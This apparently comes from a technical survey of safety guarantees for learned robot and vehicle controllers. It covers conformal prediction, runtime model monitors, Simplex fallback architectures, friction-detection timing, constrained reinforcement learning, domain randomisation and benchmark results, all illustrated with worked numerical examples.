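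This version offers safety guarantees only "under correct model calibration". A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the true frequencies, so that about 1% of the actions with a predicted risk of 1% lead to a violation. Training does not ensure this, and the predictions are least reliable in situations that are rare in the data, including some where a shield matters most. Sampling adds a smaller error, since five violations in 512 futures would pass the test but are consistent with a risk of about 2.5% under the model.

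### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction measures a model's errors on data not used to train it, so the model doesn't need to be calibrated. Suppose a car predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and engineers have recorded the prediction errors for 99 pedestrians. To draw a circle that will contain the next pedestrian with 95% probability, they center it on the predicted position and use the 95th smallest error, say 0.8 m, as its radius.

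The proof uses a ranking of all 100 errors from smallest to largest. If the new error comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 95% chance of being in the lowest 95 places, which means it is no larger than the 95th smallest old error. For n old errors and a permitted failure rate α, the bound is the old error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

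This works for any model, although a poor one produces large circles. It also works for small samples, since 19 prediction errors are enough for 95% coverage. Rare failures again require a lot of data, with 999 errors needed for 99.9% coverage and 999,999 for a failure rate of one in a million.

The 95% coverage is an average over all the sets of 99 pedestrians the engineers might have recorded. For the set they have, the true coverage usually lies between 90% and 98%. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule that gives a stated confidence in the coverage. For 95% coverage with 95% confidence, the formula needs at least 600 errors, and with exactly 600 it uses the largest one.

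The ranking argument requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Errors sampled independently from the same distribution are exchangeable. Successive errors on a single drive usually aren't, because a model that mispredicts a pedestrian's movement at one moment will probably mispredict it again a tenth of a second later. Engineers therefore often treat a whole run as one data point and use its largest error as the score.

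### Conformal reachability

A safety proof has to cover a sequence of states, and each prediction starts from an earlier one. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* handles this by combining conformal prediction with reachable sets. Its method, ReCORS, trains a neural network to predict the next state and a policy to control the system. Training favours policies whose predicted states stay safe even with an allowance for prediction error, and gradually increases the number of steps that must be safe.

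The guarantee comes from a separate check of the finished policy:

1. The researchers record 1,000 runs and measure the prediction error at each step.
2. They use conformal prediction to choose error margins that should hold for a whole run with 90% probability.
3. They predict the runs from 2,000 new starting states and add the margins, which gives a reachable set for each step.
4. They count the starting states from which none of these sets touches an unsafe state.

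If V of N starting states pass, the bound on the probability of a safe run is

(V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α)(1 − δ)

The square root allows for the limited number of starting states. With the paper's values, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is at most 83%, even if all 2,000 pass. A higher bound would require a smaller α and therefore wider margins.

Long runs also need more data. One version of the method divides the permitted 10% failure rate equally among the steps. Over 50 steps, each may fail 0.2% of the time, so the margin is the second-largest of the 1,000 errors. For more than 100 steps, 1,000 runs are too few.

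The theorem assumes 90% coverage for every starting state, whereas standard conformal prediction guarantees it only on average. Coverage could be nearly perfect from easy starting states and much worse from difficult ones. This difference has little effect on the final bound when almost all starting states pass, because adding the two failure probabilities gives nearly the same bound and requires only average coverage.

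The researchers tested ReCORS in seven simulated settings, including lane following and drones. When balancing a pole on a cart, ReCORS guaranteed a high probability of safety for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the five comparison methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Two of those methods matched it on drones, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still. In several other tasks, some comparison methods earned higher rewards but had much weaker guarantees. ReCORS assumes that the controller can observe the state perfectly.

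### When a new policy changes the data

The 1,000 runs in this check all come from one policy, but reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy, and a new policy can change the errors. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car. If the car accelerates instead, the pedestrian may behave differently, and the old errors are no longer exchangeable with the new error.

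Changing the error margin can itself change the prediction errors. Suppose a car starts with a cautious margin of 2 m, drives slowly, and finds that 95% of errors are below 0.8 m. If it then reduces the margin to 0.8 m, it passes pedestrians closer and faster, they stop or jump back, and the errors grow. The 0.8 m bound was correct for the earlier, slower driving but no longer covers 95% of errors.

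To prevent this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues enlarge the margin before each policy update. They assume that the pedestrian's movement is Lipschitz continuous in the car's actions, which limits how far a change in driving can shift the pedestrian's path. If the new plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.2 m/s², and each 1 m/s² of change can shift the path by at most 1.5 m, the car increases its margin by 0.3 m to 1.1 m. It measures the errors again after driving with the new plan.

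This restores the guarantee by bringing back the smoothness assumption that conformal prediction was supposed to avoid. The assumption is also doubtful for people. A pedestrian at the kerb either crosses or waits, and a tiny change in the car's speed can change that decision and shift the pedestrian's later position by several metres.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a margin that stays the same when it is recalculated from the errors a car observes while driving with it. The guarantee applies at that stable point. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), related work on repeated calibration proves convergence under certain conditions but not coverage after each update. Other methods adjust the margin continuously during operation but guarantee only a long-run average, which a car could meet even if most of its failures came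 in one week of fog.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, estimate a new policy's risk by reweighting past results from a safe policy. This is possible because the designer knows exactly how the two policies differ. If the safe policy chose an action 10% of the time and the new policy would choose it 30% of the time, each past result of that action counts three times. The method limits the ratio between these probabilities so that the estimated risk stays within the designer's tolerance. The new policy cannot take an action that the safe policy never took, because there are no past results to reweight.

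Prinster and colleagues tested the method on answering medical questions, choosing experiments for a learning algorithm, and designing biological molecules. A robot makes many decisions in each run, and their ratios multiply. A ratio of 1.1 per step becomes almost 14,000 over 100 steps, so the estimate depends on a handful of past runs. The method also assumes that the environment responds to each action as it did before.

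That condition can fail even if the policy stays the same. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms among the conditions that may differ between the data and the road. Its method widens the margins to allow for such shifts, which requires some limit on how large the shifts can be.

### What the probabilities refer to

The 95% confidence of a robust shield applies to the learned ranges, which are either right for every run or wrong for every run. The budget separately limits the risk during a run. The 90% in conformal reachability applies mainly to the next run, so some runs may exceed the error margins even when the method works as intended.

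The robust shield assumes a finite set of states that captures everything relevant to safety, independent samples of every transition, and often a minimum probability. Conformal reachability assumes none of these. Its largest test problem had 72 observed variables. The final check of each policy used 3,000 runs, a number that does not depend on the number of variables. But more variables can still make predictions worse and the margins too wide to prove anything.

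A conformal guarantee no longer saves data if it has to cover training. Like other shields, a robust shield covers every policy that follows it, so policy updates need no new samples. A conformal guarantee needs fresh runs for each new policy, unless the designer can limit the effect of the change. The I-24 cruise controller went through 2,500 rounds of training. Recording 1,000 calibration runs for each round would take 2.5 million runs, and each new policy would have to start those runs without a guarantee of its own.

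## Checking the model in operation and falling back to a simpler controller

A bound learned from last month's data may not hold today, because roads ice over and motors wear out. But a car can compare its model's predictions with what happens as it drives. If it detects a mismatch early enough and has a safe response ready, a proof about the model is useful even though the model will sometimes be wrong.

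### Justified speculative control

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) introduced justified speculative control, a learning algorithm built around this comparison. An engineer first writes a model that lists the actions allowed in each state and gives differential equations for the motion that follows. The engineer then uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that no sequence of allowed actions leads to an unsafe state as long as the equations hold. Another tool, ModelPlex, converts the model into two arithmetic tests to run at every step.

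The controller monitor checks whether a proposed action is allowed. The model monitor checks whether the model's equations could have produced the new state from the previous state and the action. For example, if a car at position p and speed v accelerates at A for t seconds, its new speed must be v + At and its new position p + vt + At²/2.

While the model monitor passes, the learner chooses among the actions that the controller monitor allows. If the model monitor fails, the learner may choose any action, because the proof that excluded the other actions relied on a model that has turned out to be wrong. On ice, for example, a forbidden swerve may be the only way to avoid a crash. In one variant, the learner responds to a mismatch by trying to move closer to the states that the model describes.

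Fulton and Platzer tested the algorithm on a simulated cruise controller that could brake, accelerate or hold its speed relative to the car ahead. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policy from each of 12,848 starting states from which a crash was avoidable. Ordinary reinforcement learning crashed from 10,492 of them, and the version with monitors crashed from none. But the monitored car fell so far behind that it lost the leader in 96% of cases, and it followed the leader properly from only 473 starting states, compared with 72 for the ordinary version.

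The researchers then made the model wrong by suddenly moving the cars two units closer together in 5% of steps. The monitored policy crashed from 5 starting states and the ordinary one from 10,561. With jumps in half of all steps, the monitored policy crashed from 41 starting states and the variant that tries to return to modelled states crashed from 34, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

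### What is still proved after a mismatch

If every transition so far has passed the model monitor, the current state is safe, and the next allowed action is safe provided the model's equations hold for one more step. After a failed check, nothing is proved, and only a few simulations support the hope that the system will return to modelled states. The monitor also checks each transition only after it has happened, so it cannot prevent a crash that occurs during the first transition that doesn't match the model.

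After the model check has failed, passing it later does not by itself restore the safety guarantee. Suppose a car leaves a patch of ice at 20 m/s, 30 m from the stop line, and the road ahead is dry. The car's motion again matches the dry-road equations exactly, so the check passes, but the car needs 33.3 m to stop. The proof applies again only when the check passes and the car is in a state from which it can stop in time.

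Gentle braking shows little about how much grip a road has, so on a slippery road the model passes every check until the car brakes harder than the road allows, which may be at the last possible moment.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a continuous estimate of the model's error instead of a pass-or-fail result. A warehouse robot would treat a rarely used shortcut as unproved, even if its model predicted no danger there. The proposal is a research agenda and has no experiments yet.

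### The Simplex architecture

Justified speculative control has no fixed plan for what to do after a mismatch. The Simplex architecture does. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while the system runs. It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller, such as a learned policy, without any guarantee
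- a simple controller that engineers have verified
- a decision module that chooses which of them is in charge

The decision module can also return control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. The two controllers do not need the same abilities. For example, a learned policy may be able to drive across a city while the verified controller can only stop the car. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to the design. The backup controllers and recovery-based shields described earlier follow the same pattern.

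The decision module needs an estimate of the states from which the simple controller can still recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the quality of this estimate limits how well the switching rule can work. This limit is especially serious when the dynamics are unknown. Simplex was designed for untrusted software on a machine that the engineers understand, but an unknown condition such as a slippery road affects the simple controller as well as the learned policy. A decision module that assumes a dry road may leave the learned policy in control until the simple controller can no longer stop the car in time.

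The decision module therefore needs to check the model as well as the state. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends checking whether the observations are fresh, the model applies, the evidence supports its risk bounds, and the backup manoeuvre is feasible. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception, where different algorithms or sensors make it less likely that both channels fail in the same way.

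### The timing condition

A fallback prevents harm only if

t_detect + t_switch + t_recover < t_harm

where t_harm is the time from the moment the model becomes wrong until the harm would occur. For a car it is easier to compare distances, because braking also delays the moment at which the car would reach the line.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s when the dry road turns to packed snow, 120 m before a stop line. Its tyres can now deliver only 3 m/s². Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026), in *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, developed a detector that recognises snow and ice from ordinary signals such as wheel speeds, even when the car is cruising. They expect a delay of about 3 seconds. If switching controllers and building up brake pressure take another half second, the distances are:

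- detection: 3 × 20 = 60 m
- switching: 0.5 × 20 = 10 m
- stopping: 20² / (2 × 3) = 66.7 m

The total is 136.7 m, so the alarm comes 16.7 m too late. The car starts to brake 50 m from the line and crosses it at 10 m/s. The late alarm still helps, because a car that relied on the dry-road model would cross at 14.1 m/s, with twice the kinetic energy. If the car had approached at 18.3 m/s instead of 20 m/s, it would have stopped in time.

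A faster detector may still raise the alarm too late. Oeltjen, Sobolewski and colleagues (2025), in *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing*, detect a skid by comparing a car's commanded speed and turning rate with the measured ones. On a one-tenth-scale race car, their method caught all 148 skids in 56 runs and raised two false alarms, both after the car lightly touched a wall. Its detection times differed from those on video by 0.4 to 0.6 seconds on average. But the method cannot detect anything until the tyres slip. If the stop-line car does not brake until 33.3 m from the line, even an instant alarm comes 33.3 m too late.

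Cars can avoid the detection delay if they receive data about the snow before they reach it. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) estimates friction from recordings of completed drives, which connected cars could share. The estimates are more accurate than those from common methods that run during the drive, but the map may be out of date by the time the next car arrives.

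Many cars do not adjust for friction. Hariharan and colleagues note that automatic emergency braking assumes a dry road to avoid false alarms. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025), which studies automatic braking with radio links between vehicles, lists unknown low friction as a separate cause of crashes. The system miscalculates the last moment when braking can prevent a crash. Once the true last moment has passed, the vehicles will crash unless someone steers away or the other vehicle brakes hard.

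### What the fallback assumes

Stopping a car safely requires friction, working brakes and a place where a stationary car is not a danger. In a model that contains only the car and the line, a stopped car remains safe forever. A car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing is much less safe, so a safety proof that ends with the car at rest has to include the surroundings.

Some machines cannot simply stop. A hovering drone needs battery power, working rotors and an estimate of its position, and an aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air. A walking robot in mid-stride may need several more steps before it can stand still, and cutting its power makes it fall.

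In one set of driving simulations, failed recovery caused more mission failures than late or missed detection. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty commands that made it skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or run out of fuel. Their monitor predicted the consequences of each command and, if necessary, switched to a fallback that slowed the car and kept it in its lane. The share of successful missions rose from 44% to 73%. Among the failures they analysed, 30 occurred when the fallback took over but could not recover, and 9 involved late or missed detection. The proportions may be different for collisions, because these counts cover failed missions.

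Engineers can prove the fallback safe for a wider range of conditions than the learned policy needs. A fallback proved safe on snow also works on a dry road, but it has to take over much earlier. A friction monitor lets the car brake later on dry roads, but the guarantee then depends on how often the monitor fails to detect snow. If one approach in 100 is on snow and the monitor misses 8% of those, one approach in 1,250 has no valid guarantee.

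### False alarms and missed alarms

That 8% is the rate at which Hariharan and colleagues' better classifier missed snow or ice in short windows of driving data. It recognised 98% of the windows from dry or damp roads. These figures may be too favourable, because overlapping windows from the same drive could appear in both the training and test data. The researchers also left out wet roads.

The detector produces ten results a second, so even a 2% false-alarm rate means about 12 false alarms a minute on a dry road. To reduce these, the software smooths its output over 30 successive results, which causes most of the three-second delay. Less smoothing would give earlier warnings but more false ones.

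Similar problems arise for robots that act on camera images, where engineers have no simple equation to check. One solution is a world model, a neural network trained to predict what the robot will observe next. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained one on successful runs of a two-armed robot that a person controlled remotely to handle cables in a data centre. Their monitor raises an alarm when the model's uncertainty estimate exceeds a threshold. On average it correctly classified 95% of failed runs and 88% of normal ones, but the test set contained only nine failures and seven normal runs.

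The threshold came from conformal prediction on normal runs, which limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed failures. If one run in 1,000 fails, a monitor with these rates raises about 121 false alarms for each actual failure. Each false alarm triggers a fallback, which may carry its own risks.

The model's uncertainty can also be low when its predictions are wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. They tested the filter from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025). That filter measures disagreement among a group of predictions. Disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed, because the predictions were all wrong in the same way. The difference between predicted and observed states rose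 sharply as soon as the car entered the zone. A filter that became more cautious as this difference grew steered the car away in time.

Cao and Bansal also tested their filter on a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded throws and counted how many failures each filter prevented. When the camera images arrived late, the best alternative prevented half as many failures as theirs. When they disturbed the model's predictions in a simulated task with another arm, the disagreement-based filter had the fewest failures, but it intervened so often that the arm frequently stalled.

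Ward and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with uncertainty detecting 95% of failures and prediction error 87.5%. With nine failed runs, that difference is less than one run. The two signals also suit different problems. Uncertainty tends to rise when a scene looks unfamiliar, whereas prediction error rises when a familiar-looking scene responds differently. The division is not strict, since Ward and colleagues' uncertainty score also rose when they reduced friction in a simulated pushing task.

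Cao and Bansal state that their filter has no formal safety guarantee. Their theorem bounds only how often the prediction error exceeds the filter's margin. With the settings for the real arm, the bound is 45% of steps plus a term that shrinks over longer runs, and it holds with 75% probability.

Other monitors use the policy's internal activity. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, break the internal activity of a camera-based policy into features with meanings such as "gripper closing next". In simulation, their monitor caught 99% of one policy's failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. On a real arm putting a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in eight successful runs. In a cup-stacking task, it caught every failure with the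 second cup but none with the first. The real failures were harder to learn from because the operator stopped the arm about two seconds after something went wrong.

Combining monitors catches more errors but also rejects more correct results. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used three monitors on a program that locates the runway in synthetic images of landings. One checked whether the aircraft was within its operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to be used. Another checked for unusual image properties such as brightness, and the third for unusual activity inside the network. Together they reduced undetected errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of images but rejected correct results in 31% of images. The researchers consider this loss of availability too high for safety-critical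 use.

### Slow drift

A sudden patch of snow causes a large error in the model's predictions, while worn brakes cause a small one at every stop. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore recommends that monitors look for both single unusual observations and gradual shifts across many.

Suppose a car's braking limit falls by 0.01 m/s² with each stop, and a monitor compares each stop with the average of the previous 20. The difference is about 0.1 m/s², so it would never reach an alarm threshold of 0.5 m/s². After 200 stops the limit has fallen from 6 to 4 m/s², and the car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s instead of 33.3 m.

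Comparing the measured deceleration at each stop with the 6 m/s² assumed in the proof would reveal the decline, but a small decline takes many stops to distinguish from measurement noise. If each measurement has a random error of 0.5 m/s², the monitor has to average about 225 stops before a constant shortfall of 0.1 m/s² is three times the error in the average. Until then, a safety margin in the proof has to cover the shortfall.

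Conformal thresholds have the same weakness. Ward and colleagues warn that hardware wear and sensor drift invalidate the calibrated false-alarm rate, and they suggest recalibrating during long deployments. But if engineers recalibrate only on recent runs, the monitor will treat worn brakes as normal, so they also need to test the brakes against the value the proof assumes.

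## Training robots for safety without a proof

The stop-line proof depends on very few numbers, so engineers can check a car's brakes against the value it assumes. A proof for a walking robot would depend on far more numbers, and most robots have no proof that covers the whole machine. Researchers usually train the robot's policy in a simulator to behave safely, transfer it to the real robot, and judge it by its performance in tests.

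### Why proofs rarely cover a whole robot

A four-legged robot with three motors in each leg has 12 joints. The angle and speed of each joint make 24 state variables, and the position, orientation and motion of the body add another 12. Exact reachability calculations store a value for every point on a grid, and with just ten values per variable this grid would have 10³⁶ points. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of these exact calculations at about six continuous variables.

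Contact with the ground also violates an assumption in many of the earlier proofs, that the dynamics vary smoothly from state to state. A foot swings freely until it lands, and then its speed drops almost instantly. Each of the four feet can be on or off the ground, which gives 16 combinations with different equations of motion. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) describes constructing a valid barrier function for this kind of contact as exceptionally difficult. Engineers often simplify the robot to a point that moves and turns, but a proof about the point does not rule out a knee hitting a box.

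A robot arm's dynamics also change when it grasps a load, such as a 2 kg box. Brunke and colleagues note that the payload's mass distribution may be unknown in advance.

Robots that rely on cameras do not measure their state directly. Three greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels contain 12,288 numbers, none of which is the distance to an obstacle. A proof about distances therefore also needs a bound on the error of the software that estimates them.

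### Training in simulation

Engineers train the policy, a neural network, in a simulator that computes the forces and contacts on the robot over very short time steps. The simulated robot can fall thousands of times during training without breaking anything, and engineers then copy the trained network to the real machine. Simpler software usually runs the fastest control loop. On the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, the policy that Shirwatkar and colleagues use chooses target joint positions 50 times a second, and a conventional controller converts them into motor torques.

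Researchers use this approach for many kinds of robot. *CBF-RL* (2025) trains humanoids to walk, and *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026) trains the humanoid Digit in the MuJoCo simulator. Shirwatkar and colleagues cite 2025 work that transferred camera-guided hand movements from simulation to humanoids. Brunke and colleagues' review describes an earlier example, a quadrotor that learned to fly by camera entirely in simulation and then avoided collisions better in the real world.

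The difference between the simulator and the real robot is called the sim-to-real gap. It is another form of model error, with the simulator as the model instead of the equations used in a proof.

### Limits on expected cost

The usual way to include safety in this training is the expected-cost limit described earlier, which gives a constrained Markov decision process:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

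Here π is the policy, J_r is its expected total reward, J_c is its expected total cost, and d is the limit. The algorithm can estimate both totals from recorded runs, so it needs no equation for the dynamics.

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ. The policy maximises

J_r − λ(J_c − d)

while the algorithm raises λ whenever the cost exceeds d and lowers it, but never below zero, whenever the cost is under d. In an exercise from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one policy earns a reward of 90 at a cost of 12, another earns 70 at a cost of 5, and the limit is 8. Their penalised scores are 90 − 4λ and 70 + 3λ, so the first policy wins until λ reaches about 2.9.

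Suppose λ starts at zero and changes each round by a tenth of the difference between the cost and the limit. The first policy wins for eight rounds, all of them over the limit, until λ reaches 3.2 and the second policy wins. Its cost is below the limit, so λ falls, and two rounds later the first policy wins again. In the long run the average cost is exactly 8, but three rounds in seven exceed the limit.

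A neural network changes more gradually, but it can swing in a similar way. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) notes that a common Lagrangian algorithm's policies are safe only asymptotically, so the policies it uses during training have no safety guarantee.

Constrained policy optimisation, a method from 2017, is designed to keep the policy within the cost limit at every update. It considers only small changes to the current policy, estimates the cost of each from existing data, and picks the best one whose estimated cost is within the limit. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), the cost can exceed the limit only by a small error term, but each update takes more computation.

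Even a policy that meets the limit exactly may be unacceptable. Suppose the limit is 0.01 crashes per trip, and 1% of trips are on ice. A policy that never crashes on a dry road and always crashes on ice has an expected cost of

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

so it satisfies the constraint. The algorithm has no reason to improve its driving on ice if that would reduce the reward elsewhere. A limit on the probability of a crash would not help, because that probability is also 1%. The designer could set a separate limit for icy trips, but would first have to think of ice as a condition and collect enough icy trips to estimate the cost. The average also depends on the weather in the training data. In a town where 20% of trips are on ice, the same policy crashes on one trip in five.

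### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation prepares a policy for dynamics that the designer does not know exactly. Before each simulated run, the program draws new values for the uncertain properties. For a walking robot, it might draw a friction coefficient between 0.4 and 1.2, a payload of up to 5 kg, a delay of up to 20 milliseconds, and a motor strength between 80% and 120% of the specification. A policy that relies on one exact value will fail in many of these runs, so training favours policies that work across the range.

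Engineers can measure how well the finished policy performs across the range. If it completes 3,000 fresh runs without a fall, they can be 95% confident that it falls in at most 0.1% of runs drawn in the same way. This statistical guarantee covers only the simulator and the chosen distribution. The real robot may be outside the range, for example because the floor has a friction coefficient of 0.3 or the motors have slack in their gears that the simulator leaves out.

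A good average over the range can also conceal failures that occur when several properties are extreme at once. If the program draws the four properties independently and evenly, all four fall in the worst tenth of their ranges in only one run in 10,000. A policy could fail every time on a slippery floor with a heavy load, slow commands and weak motors, and the 3,000-run test would probably not include that combination. Brunke and colleagues describe adversarial training as one response, in which a second learner chooses the disturbances and is rewarded for destabilising the robot. This concentrates training on difficult cases, although it may still overlook some.

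*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* warns that widening the randomisation ranges too far can make training unstable. It also proves that a policy that reacts only to the present state loses performance if two environments need different actions in the same state. Suppose a long stride is best on rubber and a short one on wet tiles, and the wrong stride loses 10 points. A policy that takes the long stride with probability p loses, on average, 10(1 − p) points on rubber and 10p on tiles, so it loses at least 5 on one of them. More training cannot remove this loss, because the present state does not show which floor the robot is on.

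### Measuring the real robot and adapting to it

System identification reduces the uncertainty by fitting the simulator to measurements from the real machine. Engineers might weigh the robot, time its motors, and record how it moves in response to known commands. They can then randomise the simulator's parameters within a narrow range around the measured values. El Mabsout distinguishes between identifying the system once before deployment and repeating the process during operation, which lets the controller follow changes in its surroundings. Either way, the measurements improve only the estimates of quantities that the simulator includes.

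Online adaptation lets the policy respond to recent experience. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, one network condenses recent transitions into a few numbers that describe the environment, and the policy receives these as an extra input. A robot that has just slipped can then change its stride. The method also predicts the whole distribution of future costs. The robot acts cautiously at first by giving more weight to bad outcomes, then reduces that weight as its estimate of the environment improves.

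As with the tyre monitors, a robot may have to slip before it can detect a slippery floor. The network has also learned to recognise only the kinds of environment that the simulator produced, so it may mistake a new kind for one of those. The safety requirement is again a limit on expected cost.

### What the benchmarks found

Researchers compare these methods with safety filters on shared sets of simulated tasks. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) trained policies with a barrier filter whose model was learned from 10,000 recorded transitions. The model adds features to the state so that linear equations can predict how the state changes. The filter adds a safety margin equal to the 95th percentile of the model's prediction error. The table compares the filter with a Lagrangian method by the share of time steps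 that broke the safety limit and the average reward per run.

| Task | Filter: unsafe steps | Filter: reward | Lagrangian: unsafe steps | Lagrangian: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0% | 88.6 | 20.4% | 34.0 |
| Moving the cart along a set path | 0% | 97.0 | 33.2% | 20.8 |
| Quadrotor following a path | 0.4% | 170.6 | 1.5% | 194.3 |
| Two-legged walker with a speed limit | 37.0% | 2,607 | 3.3% | 2,801 |
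| Running "half-cheetah" with a speed limit | 82.8% | 2,290 | 97.7% | 6,781 |

The filter did best on the cart and much worse than the Lagrangian method on the walker. Kushwaha and Biron attribute the difference to the prediction error, which was about 0.001 for the cart and 0.7 for the walker, because each footfall changes the walker's speed too sharply for the linear model. If the walker is 0.1 units below its speed limit, for example, the added margin means the filter must choose an action that leaves it about 0.7 units below the limit at the next step. If the motors cannot do that, the program relaxes the condition and the guarantee no longer holds.

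These comparisons used only three training runs per method, and the filter's result on the walker varied widely between runs. The filter's lead on the cart depends on the measure of safety. The environment's own cost score reverses the ranking there, with 9.6 per run for the filter and 1.7 for the Lagrangian method when balancing.

Oh and colleagues obtained a much better result for filters on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. In one task, a small car had to reach a goal among pillars, and in the other it had to circle quickly inside a square wall. Their filter used model predictive shielding, with a learned fallback policy that had to bring the car safely to a stop. It had no violations in any of five training runs on either task, and it earned at least as much reward as constrained policy optimisation and an algorithm that ended each run after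 a violation.

They also prove that a perfect filter does not reduce the best performance a learner can eventually reach. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action would leave the largest safe invariant set. The best safe policy never takes such an action, so the filter leaves it unchanged and the learner can still reach it. The recovery-based shield described earlier reduced performance because the region it could prove safe was much smaller than that set.

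However, a filter can prevent every violation only if it knows exactly what might happen next. In the experiments, the filter predicted the car's motion with the simulator the car was driving in, so there was no model error. A second version, which used a neural network's estimate of safety instead of simulating ahead, still had some violations, though fewer than the two comparison methods.

Other results also favour filters on small, well-modelled problems. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a shielded learner stayed safe throughout training on tasks such as grid worlds. It also earned more reward than constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian method, which seemed to learn the constraint but not the task.

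Constrained training still leaves some violations. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of such methods, found that they struggled to reach zero violations even with a cost limit of zero. One likely reason is that a batch of runs without violations contains little information about how to prevent them. Newer methods do better. The method in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) violated a constraint in 0.48% of runs on a car-driving task, compared with 6.56% for a competing method, but earned a lower reward (28.6 instead of 30.7). At that violation rate, a robot making 100 runs a day would still have a violation about every two days.

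### Adding a filter to a trained robot

Some researchers combine safety training with a filter. The study of Digit compared four versions of the walking policy in simulation. The ordinary policy scored 1.0 on a measure of violations. Adding a filter reduced the score to 0.23, and training with a safety term in the reward, without a filter, reduced it to 0.13. The version with both had no measured violations. A policy that already tends to choose safe actions needs fewer and smaller corrections from the filter.

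*CBF-RL* uses the filter during simulated training and then removes it because humanoids have little computing power to spare and their noisy sensors make state estimates inaccurate. The trained policy kept its safe behaviour in the tests, but no barrier proof applies to it without the filter.

Shirwatkar and colleagues kept the filter running on the Go2. Their walking policy takes a list of places for the robot to put its feet. The filter simulates the next few footsteps with a detailed model of the whole robot. If it predicts a collision, it tries hundreds of alternative foot placements and picks a combination that is safer but still close to the original plan. It updates the plan about three times a second, while the walking policy runs 50 times a second.

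In simulated rooms full of small obstacles, the filter reduced the time steps in which the robot touched an obstacle to about 30 per run. Barrier and reachability filters based on a much simpler model of the robot allowed more contacts and changed the robot's path more. Most of the remaining contacts happened while a leg was swinging between safe footholds, a motion that the choice of foothold does not fully control.

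Extra computation made the plans better but the robot less safe. Raising the number of search rounds from one to six cut predicted violations from 12.8 to 6.5 per run, but actual contacts rose from 29.5 to 45.8. The calculation took 0.64 seconds instead of 0.13, and the robot had already moved by the time the plan was ready.

The real Go2 completed all its runs among obstacles. It walked on flat ground while connected by cable to an external computer, and the filter received the shape and position of every obstacle in advance. Shirwatkar and colleagues state that their method has no theoretical guarantee of safety.

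### Exploring from a cautious policy

A policy trained in simulation can keep improving on the real robot if something limits the risk. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* does this with an algorithm called SOOPER, which starts from a cautious policy that the designer gets from a simulator or old data.

During each run, SOOPER adds up the cost so far. Before each action, it estimates the further cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy to the end, and it raises the estimate where its model is uncertain. Suppose the limit is 10 and the total so far is 6. The new policy may act if the estimate is 3, but the cautious policy takes over if the estimate is 5, because the total would reach 11.

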